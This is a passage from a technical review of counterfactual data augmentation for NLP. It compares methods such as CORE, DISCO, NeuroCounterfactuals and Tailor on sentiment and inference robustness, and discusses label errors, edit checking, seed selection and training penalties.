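Here $\mathcal{M}_t$ and $\mathcal{M}_s$ are the teacher's and student's boundaries. Smaller edits reduce $\alpha$, and edits that cross the boundary in more places reduce $\varepsilon$. On this analysis, ideal counterfactuals are close to their seeds and widely spread, whereas CATfOOD counts closeness to the seed as a lack of diversity. The result assumes the student matches the teacher on every training pair, and it concerns how well the student imitates the teacher, not accuracy on new data. Kehelella and Dutta cite CATfOOD but do not test its correlation or measure whether accuracy rises as $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$ falls.

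## Widening the edits with retrieval and prompting

An editor who keeps inserting "not" might do better with outside material or more freedom to change the text. In 2022, researchers tried both ideas for sentiment analysis and natural language inference. CORE supplies a language model with words from retrieved text, DISCO prompts a language model for many versions and filters them, and NeuroCounterfactuals rewrites most of each sentence. All three produced counterfactuals further from their seeds than human editors usually do, and improved out-of-distribution accuracy. But the detailed results suggest that which words change matters more than how many.

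### How CORE works

Dixit and colleagues built CORE in response to Joshi and He's finding about narrow edits. It creates a counterfactual in three steps:

1. A retriever searches seven or eight million short texts for ones that are related to the seed but have the opposite label.
2. CORE reduces the retrieved text to a list of keywords, leaving out determiners, conjunctions and punctuation.
3. GPT-3 receives the seed, the target label and the keywords. The prompt, which includes a few worked examples, tells it to use a few of the keywords and change little else.

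In one MNLI example, the premise gives the speaker's taxes as a hundred and thirty-five, and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". Without keywords, GPT-3 writes "My taxes are not $135". The retriever finds a sentence about a sister who spent over $2,000 on a computer she will probably never use. With keywords from that sentence, GPT-3 writes "My taxes are probably over $135", which changes the amount instead of adding a negation.

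An ordinary search engine would rank a paraphrase of the seed highest, but a paraphrase has the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues therefore trained the retriever to prefer counterfactuals to paraphrases. It turns the seed into a vector $q$ and each candidate text into a vector $p$, and the similarity $sim(q,p)$ determines the ranking. If $p^+$ is a known counterfactual and the $p_j^-$ are texts with the wrong label, such as paraphrases, training minimises

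$$-\log \frac{e^{sim(q,p^+)}}{e^{sim(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{sim(q,p_j^-)}}.$$

The loss is small when the counterfactual is much closer to the seed than the other texts are. For sentiment, the known counterfactuals were the 1,700 reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited. For inference, they came from MNLI, whose annotators wrote both an entailed and a contradictory hypothesis for each premise. Dixit and colleagues left out neutral hypotheses because including them made retrieval noisier. The retriever picked the right text from among random and similar ones about 70% of the time for MNLI and 45% for IMDb.

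CORE therefore still depends on existing counterfactuals, though only to learn what to search for. The text it searches includes Yelp reviews and SNLI pairs, and Dixit and colleagues also use both sources as out-of-distribution tests. Some of CORE's gains on those tests could come from familiar vocabulary.

### Removing parts of CORE

To measure what each part contributes, Dixit and colleagues added equal numbers of examples from different sources to the same training set and trained DeBERTa, a language model of about BERT's size. For sentiment, they added 1,700 reviews to the IMDb training set, an increase of about 7%. The table gives accuracies.

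| Added reviews | Tweets | SST-2 film reviews | Yelp | Experts' edits | Crowdworkers' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 without keywords | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| Retrieved text, unedited | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
| CORE | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 86.4 |

On the first three test sets, CORE raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 1.8 for human edits. The largest gains were on tweets and SST-2, which were not in the text CORE searches, so familiar vocabulary can't explain them. Without the retrieved keywords, GPT-3's edits raised accuracy by 2.2 points, so retrieval accounts for less than half of the improvement.

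Dixit and colleagues also added 1,700 ordinary Amazon film reviews, which lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points, a surprisingly large loss from so few correctly labelled reviews. The result makes counterfactuals look much better than new examples, but it conflicts with the equal-size comparisons described earlier and probably reflects those particular reviews more than new examples in general.

For inference, the researchers added about 9,500 examples to MNLI, or 3%. One version of CORE used TF-IDF, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. For comparison with ordinary data, they added pairs from WaNLI, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. The last column is the average over eight test sets. It excludes QNLI, which is made from questions and passages, because no model did better than guessing on it.

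| Added pairs | HANS | SNLI | Lexical inference | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-3 without keywords | 64.4 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 56.3 |
| Retrieved text, unedited | 66.5 | 83.1 | 89.7 | 56.7 |
| TF-IDF search and GPT-3 | 60.5 | 83.1 | 87.5 | 55.5 |
| CORE | 72.6 | 84.3 | 91.0 | 57.9 |
| New pairs from WaNLI | 70.9 | 84.9 | 91.0 | 57.7 |

GPT-3's own edits lowered accuracy on HANS by almost four points, while CORE's raised it by more than four. This is the best evidence that the retrieved words help. But much of CORE's advantage comes from HANS. Averaged over the other seven test sets, all six models scored between 54.8 and 55.8. New pairs from WaNLI also did almost as well as CORE, though people had checked WaNLI's labels and about 40% of CORE's were wrong. Combining these two sources of variety gave the same average as WaNLI alone.

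### When more difference does not help

Greater distance from the seeds did not by itself make better training data. On IMDb, the unedited retrieved text had an average Levenshtein distance of 0.83 from the seeds, compared with 0.51 for CORE and 0.16 for human edits. Yet it gave lower accuracy than CORE on every test in the sentiment table. On tweets and both sets of edited reviews, it also gave lower accuracy than adding no data.

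The losses on edited reviews make sense because a retrieved sentence is about another film. It differs from its seed in nearly every word, so comparing the two doesn't show which words changed the label. The retrieved sentence may also have the wrong label, since nobody checked it. GPT-3's edit returns the counterfactual to the seed's subject but keeps a few of the retrieved words.

The TF-IDF result is harder to interpret. With the same editor and number of examples, replacing the trained retriever with TF-IDF keyword search cut the HANS score from 72.6 to 60.5, well below the score without added data. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose retriever worsens the model's biases. They don't report how varied these edits were, and the edits may have been too uniform, because TF-IDF favours texts that share words with the seed and many of its keywords would already have been there.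 The experiment shows that the keywords need to be relevant to the new label, but it doesn't show that the edits varied too much.

### What kinds of edit retrieval produces

Dixit and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' rules to classify the MNLI edits that GPT-3 wrote with and without keywords.

| Type | GPT-3 without keywords | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,400 | 691 |
| Lexical | 2,184 | 1,073 |
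| Quantifier | 290 | 138 |
| Insert | 705 | 1,303 |
| Resemantic | 1,169 | 1,320 |
| Restructure | 95 | 92 |
| Delete | 94 | 79 |
| Unclassified | 3,545 | 4,577 |

With keywords, GPT-3 made about half as many negations and single-word swaps, and nearly twice as many insertions. But the mix of types became only slightly more even. By the formula used earlier for human edits, the classified edits are equivalent to 4.8 equally common types without retrieval and 4.9 with it. The eight-point difference on HANS can hardly come from such a small change in type coverage. It could come from the unclassified edits, or from more useful changes within each type.

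CORE also relies less on a few strong words. For each word in the IMDb data, Dixit and colleagues calculated how many standard errors the labels of the reviews containing it are from an even split. "Great" scored 19.4 in the seeds plus human edits and 11.2 in the seeds plus CORE's edits, and "bad" scored 16.9 and 10.5. Lower scores suggest that the edits express opinions in more varied ways. But failed edits also lower the scores, because a review that is still negative but labelled "positive" weakens the link between "bad" and the negative label.

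A smaller experiment in the appendix is less favourable to CORE. Dixit and colleagues trained models either on 6,000 SST-2 sentences or on 4,000 of them plus 2,000 counterfactuals from Polyjuice or CORE. Polyjuice's edits contained about twice as many negations and word swaps as CORE's.

| Training data | Tweets | Yelp | IMDb | Experts' edits of IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 only | 75.4 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 78.3 |
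| With Polyjuice | 75.9 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 84.7 |
| With CORE | 75.1 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 80.2 |

On ordinary text from other sources, the three models did about equally well. On edited reviews, the simpler edits helped much more. CORE was at a disadvantage, since its retriever was trained on IMDb and people had corrected Polyjuice's labels. Still, with the total dataset size fixed, CORE's wider edits gave no clear gain.

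### Showing retrieved sentences to people

Human editors can also use the same retriever for ideas. Dixit and colleagues asked people to reverse the labels of 200 MNLI pairs by editing the hypotheses. Some saw only the pair, while others also saw three retrieved sentences. Both groups were warned against relying on negation and antonyms.

Given the hypothesis that someone rarely calls by phone or webcam, an editor without suggestions wrote "You always call or webcam", and an editor with suggestions wrote "You run up a big bill on your phone calling me!" Overall, edits made with suggestions were further from their seeds, with a self-BLEU of 0.09 and a Levenshtein distance of 0.77, compared with 0.31 and 0.48 without them.

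However, the groups were not comparable. The crowdworkers who saw retrieved sentences did poor work, so Dixit and colleagues replaced them with graduate students in computer science, who might have written more inventive edits even without suggestions. Both scores also measure how far the edits are from the seed rather than how much they vary, and nobody trained a model on them. Suggestions may help, but a proper test would randomly assign people from one pool to the two groups.

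### DISCO

Chen and colleagues obtained variety by generating more edits than they needed and discarding the bad ones. DISCO edits the premise of an SNLI pair and leaves the hypothesis alone:

1. A parser divides the premise into phrases.
2. DISCO replaces one phrase with a blank and asks GPT-3 to fill it so that the pair gets a chosen new label. It repeats this for every phrase, because it can't know in advance which one will change the label.
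3. Simple rules remove fillings that copy the prompt, repeat the premise or hypothesis, or use a negation word as a shortcut.
4. A larger inference model, the teacher, checks the remaining pairs.

If $P$ is the original premise, $P'$ the edited one, $H$ the hypothesis and $l'$ the new label, the teacher calculates

$$\Delta = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H).$$

DISCO uses a teacher model to select the edits that make the new label much more probable. As Kehelella and Dutta point out, this teacher mainly filters data, so DISCO is not distillation in the usual sense.

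The filter seems to work. Annotators found that 83.1% of a sample of DISCO's edits had the intended label, about the same as for the human edits. DISCO's edits also scored as much more diverse, with a self-BLEU of 0.23 compared with 0.79 for human edits, and they were further from the original examples on the dataset distance described earlier (240 against 180). DISCO's edits probably differ on both measures because they change the original sentences more. A self-BLEU of 0.79 would be very high for sentences about unrelated pictures, but it is plausible for sentences and their own minimal edits.

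Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI pairs with and without counterfactuals. They tested out-of-distribution generalisation on QNLI and two harder subsets of MNLI pairs.

| Training data | Examples | MNLI-hard, matched | MNLI-hard, mismatched | QNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI subset | 100,000 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.4 | 65.8 |
| With human edits | 108,330 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 65.5 |
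| With DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| DISCO only | 75,000 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 64.5 | 73.1 |

DISCO raised average out-of-distribution accuracy by 2.7 points, while the human edits made almost no difference. But DISCO added about 65,000 examples and the human set only about 8,000, so the comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. On seven other tests of robustness, the human edits did better for their number. By a simple average, they raised accuracy by 3.0 points and DISCO by 5.1, with eight times as many added examples. (Chen and colleagues report a gain of 6.5 points for DISCO, apparently from a different way of averaging.)

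Quantity alone doesn't explain DISCO's results, because the model trained on all of SNLI had far more data and did worse on all three out-of-distribution tests. Training on DISCO's 75,000 examples alone also worked better than training on 100,000 ordinary pairs. But diversity isn't the only other difference between DISCO's data and ordinary SNLI. DISCO's data include the seed examples as well as the counterfactuals, and Chen and colleagues chose seeds that were ambiguous to a model, because earlier work had found that such examples improve robustness even without edits. The teacher had also been trained on MNLI, so its choices may have favoured examples that help on the MNLI tests. To isolate diversity, one could compare Kaushik and colleagues' 6,600 human edits with 6,600 filtered DISCO edits of the same seeds.

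### NeuroCounterfactuals

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) abandoned minimal editing in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, arguing that swapping a few words often produces unnatural text and may not reverse the sentiment. Their method picks out the things a sentence mentions and writes a new sentence about them with the opposite sentiment. For example, it turned "the motorcycle is the worst part in the game" into "The best part of the game is the motorcycle chase sequence."

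The new text comes from one of two versions of GPT-2, one fine-tuned only on positive film reviews and the other only on negative ones. A search procedure looks for the sentence $y$ that maximises

$$p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{j} (1 - C_j),$$

where $p$ is the probability under the version with the desired sentiment, $x$ is the opening of the seed sentence, and $C_j$ is 1 if the $j$th required word appears and 0 otherwise. The large constant $\lambda$ makes leaving out a required word costly. In one variant, $x$ is only the first word of the seed. In the other, it is the longest opening that expresses no opinion, which keeps more of the original.

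Howard and colleagues compared these rewrites with human edits and with two automatic methods that make minimal edits. One method replaces sentiment words with antonyms, and the other removes or replaces them. Each training set had 8,173 sentences. In every set but the first, 2,203 of these were counterfactuals. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracies, averaged over 30 runs, and the Levenshtein distance from the seed. "Distinct bigrams" is the Distinct-$n$ score for two-word sequences.

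| Counterfactuals | Distance | Distinct bigrams | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Words removed or replaced | 8 | 0.56 | 77.0 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
| Antonyms | 13 | 0.58 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 87.6 |
| Human edits | 20 | 0.49 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 |
| Rewrites, longer opening | 48 | 0.45 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
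| Rewrites, first word only | 89 | 0.38 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 88.5 |

The rewrites did better than both the automatic minimal edits and the same number of original sentences. This is good evidence that a counterfactual need not be minimal to be useful. But human edits, which stay much closer to their seeds, had the highest average. The automatic minimal edits may have failed because they were bad edits, not because they were small. In a sample of 50 seeds, Howard and colleagues judged that the minimal-edit methods produced an acceptable sentence with the opposite sentiment only 24% and 28% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% for the rewrites.

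The table also shows that the rewrites are the furthest from their seeds but the least varied, as measured by the share of distinct bigrams. A minimal edit keeps most of the wording of its seed, so a set of such edits is about as varied as the seeds. A rewrite relies more on phrases that the tuned GPT-2 tends to produce. Set size doesn't explain the result. Larger sets tend to score lower on this measure, but the human edits formed the largest full set and still scored higher than the rewrites.

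When Howard and colleagues removed the required words, the distance rose to 97 and the share of distinct bigrams fell to 0.32. Accuracy dropped substantially on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Without required words, the method writes a new sentence with the opposite sentiment and almost no link to the seed.

Howard and colleagues also varied the distance between seed and rewrite while keeping the generator the same. They produced several rewrites of each seed, then trained one model on the most similar rewrites and another on the least similar. The similar rewrites gave higher accuracy on Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%) and Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%), and about the same on Yelp. These differences are smaller than the usual variation between single runs, so they show at most a slight advantage for staying closer to the seed. Howard and colleagues conclude that the best degree of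 similarity lies somewhere between minimal edits and unconstrained text. This seems right for their own rewrites, but the success of the human edits suggests that the best distance depends on how well the editor chooses the changes.

Varying the subject matter did not improve out-of-domain accuracy either. Howard and colleagues replaced each required word with a related one, such as "younger sibling" for "brother", and added the rewrites to the original training set. Accuracy on experts' edits rose from 90.9% to 91.9%, but accuracy on Twitter, Yelp and Amazon fell slightly.

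### Why Tailor helped in one experiment and hurt in another

The baseline generator Tailor provides the clearest sign that the amount and purpose of an edit matter. Tailor can swap the doer and the recipient of an action, and Ross, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this edit alone to add 10,987 pairs to SNLI. Dixit and colleagues used the same edit as a baseline for CORE, and Chen and colleagues used Tailor as a baseline for DISCO. The table gives HANS accuracy.

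| Experiment | Tailor's share of the training data | Without Tailor | With Tailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 2% | 64.7 | 70.5 |
| Dixit and colleagues | 3% | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | 48% | 65.8 | 55.8 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Tailor also lowered accuracy on matched MNLI-hard pairs from 78.0% to 64.1%. The most likely reason is the share of edited data. In the linear model described earlier, narrow edits can help when they make up a tenth of the training data and hurt when they make up half.

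Ross and colleagues' results show how the harm could arise. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 59.7% on HANS pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, but fell from 99.0% to 81.3% on pairs where it does. Training on the swapped sentences made the model less likely to predict entailment when two sentences share the same words, even in some cases where entailment was correct. If 2% of the data can have this effect, 48% could easily make a model miss far too many entailments. Dixit and colleagues report only the overall HANS score, so some of CORE's gain could reflect the same shift.

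The experiments also used different task models and original data. Chen and colleagues don't state which changes they requested from Tailor, and they note that its output comes without labels, so errors may have contributed. Testing one kind of Tailor edit at several shares of the same dataset would show how much the share matters.

Tailor's success at 3% complicates the argument from narrow edits. A single type of edit, chosen because it matches a weakness that HANS tests, came within two points of CORE's varied edits. When researchers know which feature a model neglects, a narrow set of edits that targets it can be nearly as good as a wide one, though variety should be more useful when they don't know.

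### Results since 2025

In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested CORE's sentiment data with RoBERTa-large. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 86.8% on tweets and from 79.4% to 90.1% on SST-2, but fell from 94.9% to 89.7% on Yelp and from 95.2% to 93.1% on food reviews. It averaged 89.9% over the four sets, compared with 88.9% for human edits and 90.4% for easy data augmentation, which keeps the label. On this evidence, much of the benefit on tweets and SST-2 doesn't require counterfactuals.

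Their own method averaged 92.2%. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to change only a few important words, and trains the task model to represent each counterfactual differently from its seed. Small edits therefore gave the best results, although the special training may account for much of their advantage.

Recent systems have also been designed more to make edits reliable than to widen their range. Language models often fail to change the label in one attempt, so *iFlip* gives them feedback and lets them try again. In grammatical error correction, *CoCoGEC* cites evidence that indiscriminate synthetic data can make models worse, and limits which edits its counterfactuals may contain.

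Prompting a newer language model doesn't always help either. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* tested machine-written counterfactuals on XNLI, a multilingual inference dataset. Adding them to the training data lowered accuracy on human-written counterfactuals in English but raised it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Models may have had more left to learn in those languages. Weaker models also gained more from human edits in some of the earlier experiments.

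## Other explanations for the gains and losses

Sets of counterfactuals that differ in diversity usually differ in other ways too. One generator makes more labelling errors than another or starts from different seeds. Researchers often introduce a new training method together with new edits, and the edits may also happen to resemble the test data. Any of these differences could explain results that researchers have credited to diversity, and some have large effects.

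### Wrong labels

If an edit fails to change the correct label, the example enters the training set with the wrong label. About 40% of CORE's labels were wrong, and about 20% of the baseline's examples in CATfOOD failed a check of their questions and answers.

Balashankar and colleagues varied the labels and kept the number of edits fixed. They used 1,000 edited sentences that Polyjuice had generated from film reviews. People labelled 100 of them, and the researchers compared several ways of labelling the other 900. One method reverses the original review's label if the edit is a negation and keeps it otherwise. Another uses the task model, already trained on the original reviews, to label the edits.

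Their own method trains a separate "pairwise" classifier on the 100 human labels. It predicts the edited sentence's label from the seed, the seed's label and the edited sentence. A second version also receives the task model's predictions for both sentences. The table gives the task model's error rates on reviews from other sources.

| Source of the labels | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter | Average of six test sets |
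|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits added | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| Seed's label, reversed for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Task model | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| Pairwise classifier | 8.0 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Pairwise classifier with task model's predictions | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| The same, with newly generated edits | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

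The edits reduced the average error by one to two points when the pairwise classifier labelled them, but were useless or slightly harmful when the labels came from the simple rule or the task model. The task model can't correct its own mistakes. If it treats "amazing" as a sign of praise, it will also label "this movie was supposed to be amazing" as positive. The pairwise classifier is given the original sentence's label and only has to learn how adding "supposed to be" affects it.

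The last row of the table involves different edits as well as better labels. Balashankar and colleagues tuned Polyjuice to produce sentences whose labels were uncertain, which lowered the error to 9.6%. They credit this to more diverse types of edit, but they tuned it for uncertainty rather than variety. Choosing uncertain sentences from the existing pool gave an average error of 11.4%, no better than without selection.

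The same paper also has evidence that diversity helps. Removing one perturbation type from only the pairwise classifier's training data raised the task model's error on that type by less than half a point. The error rose far more in the experiment described earlier, which removed the type from the task model's training data as well. So the classifier could handle a kind of edit it had never seen, but the task model did much better with examples of it. This test used only edited sentences, so it doesn't show whether a missing type would matter on ordinary Yelp or Amazon reviews.

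Labels don't have to be perfect, at least in theory. In Joshi and He's linear model, suppose that half the training set consists of counterfactuals and that a share $\varepsilon$ of them fail: the text stays the same but gets the opposite label. The other edits change every robust feature. If the robust and spurious signals are equally strong ($\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$), least squares gives

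$$\hat{w} = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{4-\varepsilon^2}\,\big(2\mu_r,\ -\varepsilon\mu_s\big).$$

Randomly mislabelling counterfactuals shrinks all the model's weights, which doesn't affect the predicted label, and gives the spurious features a small negative weight. With 40% of the counterfactuals mislabelled, the model's accuracy is 83.7% on test data where the spurious features are uninformative, compared with 84.1% without errors. Narrow edits that cover only half of the robust signal are far more damaging in the same model, lowering accuracy by about eight points.

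This calculation assumes unlimited data and random errors. Real errors often follow a pattern, as those in the task model's labels did. If edits that insert "not" fail more often than others, the model can learn a false rule about "not", and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, prove a bound on the harm that inexact counterfactuals can do. Their edits keep the label and change a spurious feature, so the bound doesn't cover failed attempts to flip a label. In their main example, a classifier must identify a patient's condition from hospital notes. Particular caregivers tend to treat particular conditions, so the classifier may learn to recognise their writing styles instead. The remedy is to generate each note as each of $K$ caregivers would have written it. For a classifier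 $h$ trained on $N$ notes and their rewrites, the bound is

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d(Q_c, P_c) + \lambda.$$

Here $R(h)$ is the error rate when caregivers and conditions are unrelated, and $\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h)$ is the error rate on the augmented training data. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $P_c$ is the distribution of notes that caregiver $c$ would have written, and $Q_c$ is the distribution of generated ones. The distance $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. The last term, $\lambda$, is the extra error of the classifier that is best for the generated data, and it approaches zero as the rewrites become exact.

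A generator's distance $d$ increases when it leaves out kinds of notes as well as when it makes mistakes. Suppose a caregiver's real notes fall equally into four kinds. A generator that writes one kind perfectly and never writes the others has a distance of 0.75, while one that covers all four but garbles a quarter of its notes has a distance of 0.25. The accurate but narrow generator is worse by this measure, although an upper bound doesn't establish how much harm either one does in practice.

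Feder and colleagues also simulated deliberately poor edits. Augmentation beat the methods they compared it with even when the spurious features were strongly correlated with the label and the edits typically moved those features only about a fifth of the required distance.

### Checking the edits

Checking edits before using them brought a large benefit in a more recent experiment. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, studied opinions about one aspect of a product. If that aspect is the battery, a counterfactual of "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull" should reverse the opinion of the battery and keep the opinion of the screen. Their system rewrites the words about the chosen aspect, then discards candidates that fail any of six checks. For example, a classifier must detect a reversed opinion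 of the battery and an unchanged opinion of the screen.

The table compares this system with simpler ones. The edit columns give the percentage of edits that reversed the target opinion, the percentage that left other opinions unchanged, and the edits' similarity to the seed on a scale of 0 to 100. "Robustness" is the task model's score on counterfactual test pairs.

| Added training data | Target reversed | Others unchanged | Similarity | Ordinary accuracy | Robustness |
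|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| Words replaced from a list | 76.4 | 61.8 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| Edits to a graph of the meaning | 66.5 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| Prompted rewrites | 84.8 | 64.2 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| Checked rewrites | 92.4 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 74.6 |

Rafiuddin and colleagues did not measure spread or type coverage. Their only score related to diversity is similarity to the seed, and the most useful edits were the least diverse by that score. This is more evidence against aiming for distance from the seed, but the checked rewrites could still have covered more kinds of change than the prompted ones.

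The gain may come from more precise edits rather than more accurate labels. Checked and prompted rewrites differ most in whether they leave the other opinions unchanged. A rewrite that also praises the screen can still have the correct label for the battery, but a model trained on many such rewrites can rely on the overall tone of the sentence. The comparison is also limited because the test pairs appear to come from the same system as the checked rewrites, the researchers don't report how many edits each set contained, and they ran no test on out-of-distribution data.

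Newer generators can also check and correct their own work. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) present iFlip, which returns a failed edit to the generator with feedback, such as a written critique or a list of the words that most influenced the prediction. It stops once an edit succeeds, because further revision can spoil it. With Llama 3.3 70B and written critiques, 99.6% of the film-review edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction, but only 56.6% of the edits to SNLI premises did. Wang and colleagues report that training on better edits led to larger gains.

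iFlip counts an edit as successful when it changes a model's prediction, even if the correct label stays the same. In topic classification, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* reports that 73% to 92% of the edits written directly in each language changed the classifier's prediction, but many changed the text too little to alter its true topic. The paper attributes the limited gains to the resulting wrong labels. Overall performance improved when the researchers removed outputs that copied the seed or used the wrong language.

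In question answering, Kehelella and Dutta's COFFEQA uses a stricter filter. Its average gains suggest that a carefully filtered set of counterfactuals can be useful even if they stay close to their seed examples.

### Which examples to edit

Two researchers could use the same editor and get different results because they chose different seed examples. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label, and had people also write a counterfactual for each chosen example.

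The method looks for examples on which the model keeps changing its mind during training. If $P(y_i \mid x, \theta_s)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$ at training stage $s$, the variability of an example $x$ is

$$v(x) = \max_i\, \text{Var}_s\big[P(y_i \mid x, \theta_s)\big].$$

Deng and colleagues choose their seeds from the examples with the highest variability. They expect that a small edit can flip the label of such an example, which would make the pair of original and edited texts especially informative. To keep the seeds varied, they group these examples into clusters of similar texts and choose the one nearest the centre of each cluster.

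One experiment used 300 seed–counterfactual pairs from Adversarial NLI, a difficult inference dataset, and tested the task model on SNLI pairs. The model got 50.6% right with the most variable seeds and 34.6%, about chance for three labels, with the least variable ones. The number of pairs was the same and people had written all the edits, so the choice of seeds made a difference of 16 points.

The researchers removed or replaced one part of the method at a time to see what each contributes. The columns below give accuracy on the other dataset.

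| Version | Trained on SNLI, tested on Adversarial NLI | Trained on Adversarial NLI, tested on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| No clustering | 42.2 | 45.2 |
| Ordinary training | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Seeds chosen by BADGE | 42.3 | 40.9 |
| Seeds chosen by CAL | 42.7 | 40.2 |

Replacing the selection rule with BADGE or CAL, two earlier methods for selecting examples, lowered scores by up to 11 points, the largest loss in the table. But removing the clustering also lowered scores by three and six points, so part of the benefit of choosing seeds well comes from diversity among the seeds.

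Choosing different seeds also changes the edits, because every seed has its own counterfactual. The most variable seeds may have had shorter edits or different types of edits, and Deng and colleagues' results don't separate these possibilities. One could compare seeds from both groups whose edits match in type and length.

Well-chosen seed examples are not enough without label-flipping edits. Choosing examples with BADGE and adding rewrites that kept the original label raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.6 points, to 36.0%, and lowered accuracy on Adversarial NLI itself by 7.5 points.

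Larger sets of human edits had lowered accuracy on the negation stress test, but the task model trained on the chosen pairs scored 51.0%, compared with 41.0% for a model trained on an equal number of randomly chosen originals. Both models had fewer than 500 training examples, so the higher score may only mean that a small set of edits doesn't reinforce the negation shortcut enough to outweigh the edits' benefits.

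Seed selection probably matters less in larger datasets, where researchers can edit most of the examples. However, DISCO's ambiguous seeds may have contributed to its advantage over human edits.

### How the model trains on the edits

Fan and colleagues kept the edits the same but changed the training, adding two penalties that use the structure of the data. Ordinary training treats a counterfactual as just another example and doesn't use its link to the seed.

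One penalty treats the originals and the counterfactuals as two separate environments. If $f$ is the model's output and $R_E$ is its average loss in environment $E$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{E}\Big\lVert \nabla_{\omega}\, R_E(\omega \cdot f)\,\Big|_{\omega=1}\Big\rVert^2.$$

It is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in either environment. A model that relies on a feature informative only among the originals will usually fail this test, because its loss would fall if it were more confident on originals and less confident on counterfactuals.

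The other penalty takes the vectors that represent a seed and its counterfactual, removes the part of each that affects the predicted label, and penalises any difference between what remains. This encourages the model to represent the two texts in the same way apart from their labels.

The table gives average accuracy on data from other sources, first for ordinary training and then for training with the added penalties. Yang and colleagues produced one of the two automatic sets, and Wang and Culotta produced the other.

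| Training data | Bi-LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb seeds only | 62.8 | 85.4 | 90.3 |
| IMDb, human edits | 70.6 → 74.3 | 88.4 → 90.1 | 91.6 → 93.0 |
| IMDb, Yang's automatic edits | 59.0 → 60.0 | 81.2 → 84.4 | 81.6 → 87.5 |
| IMDb, Wang and Culotta's automatic edits | 61.9 → 64.0 | 86.8 → 87.8 | 83.8 → 88.8 |
| SNLI, human edits | 34.7 → 36.2 | 63.5 → 64.7 | 71.0 → 72.7 |

The penalties helped in all twelve comparisons, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The range of edits was therefore not the only thing limiting these models. But the edits still mattered more. With ordinary training, RoBERTa scored eight to ten points higher with human edits than with automatic ones. Even with the penalties, automatic edits left it below the 90.3% that it reached with no edits at all. (Human edits are probably more accurate as well as more varied, so this gap doesn't measure diversity.)

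Fan and colleagues designed the penalties to correct myopia, the neglect of robust features that the edits leave unchanged, but it isn't clear that the penalties do this. In Joshi and He's linear model, the augmented data don't distinguish those features from spurious ones, so a penalty that favours features with the same meaning in both environments doesn't favour either group over the other. The classifier that ignores both groups already has the lowest squared error on the combined data and a penalty of zero, so adding the penalty doesn't change the solution.

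The gains on real text must then come from something that the linear model leaves out. The penalties may simply keep a large network from overfitting to the quirks of edited text. One could test this by applying them to narrow and wide sets of equally accurate edits. If the penalties cure myopia, they should help more with the narrow sets. RoBERTa gained more with automatic edits, which fits that explanation, but those edits probably also contain more errors.

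Other results also suggest that training methods matter. Deng and colleagues trained their model only on the features that differ noticeably between a seed and its counterfactual, which accounts for 1.2 and 2.9 points in their table. In SALAD, small edits combined with a special training method did better than CORE's wider edits.

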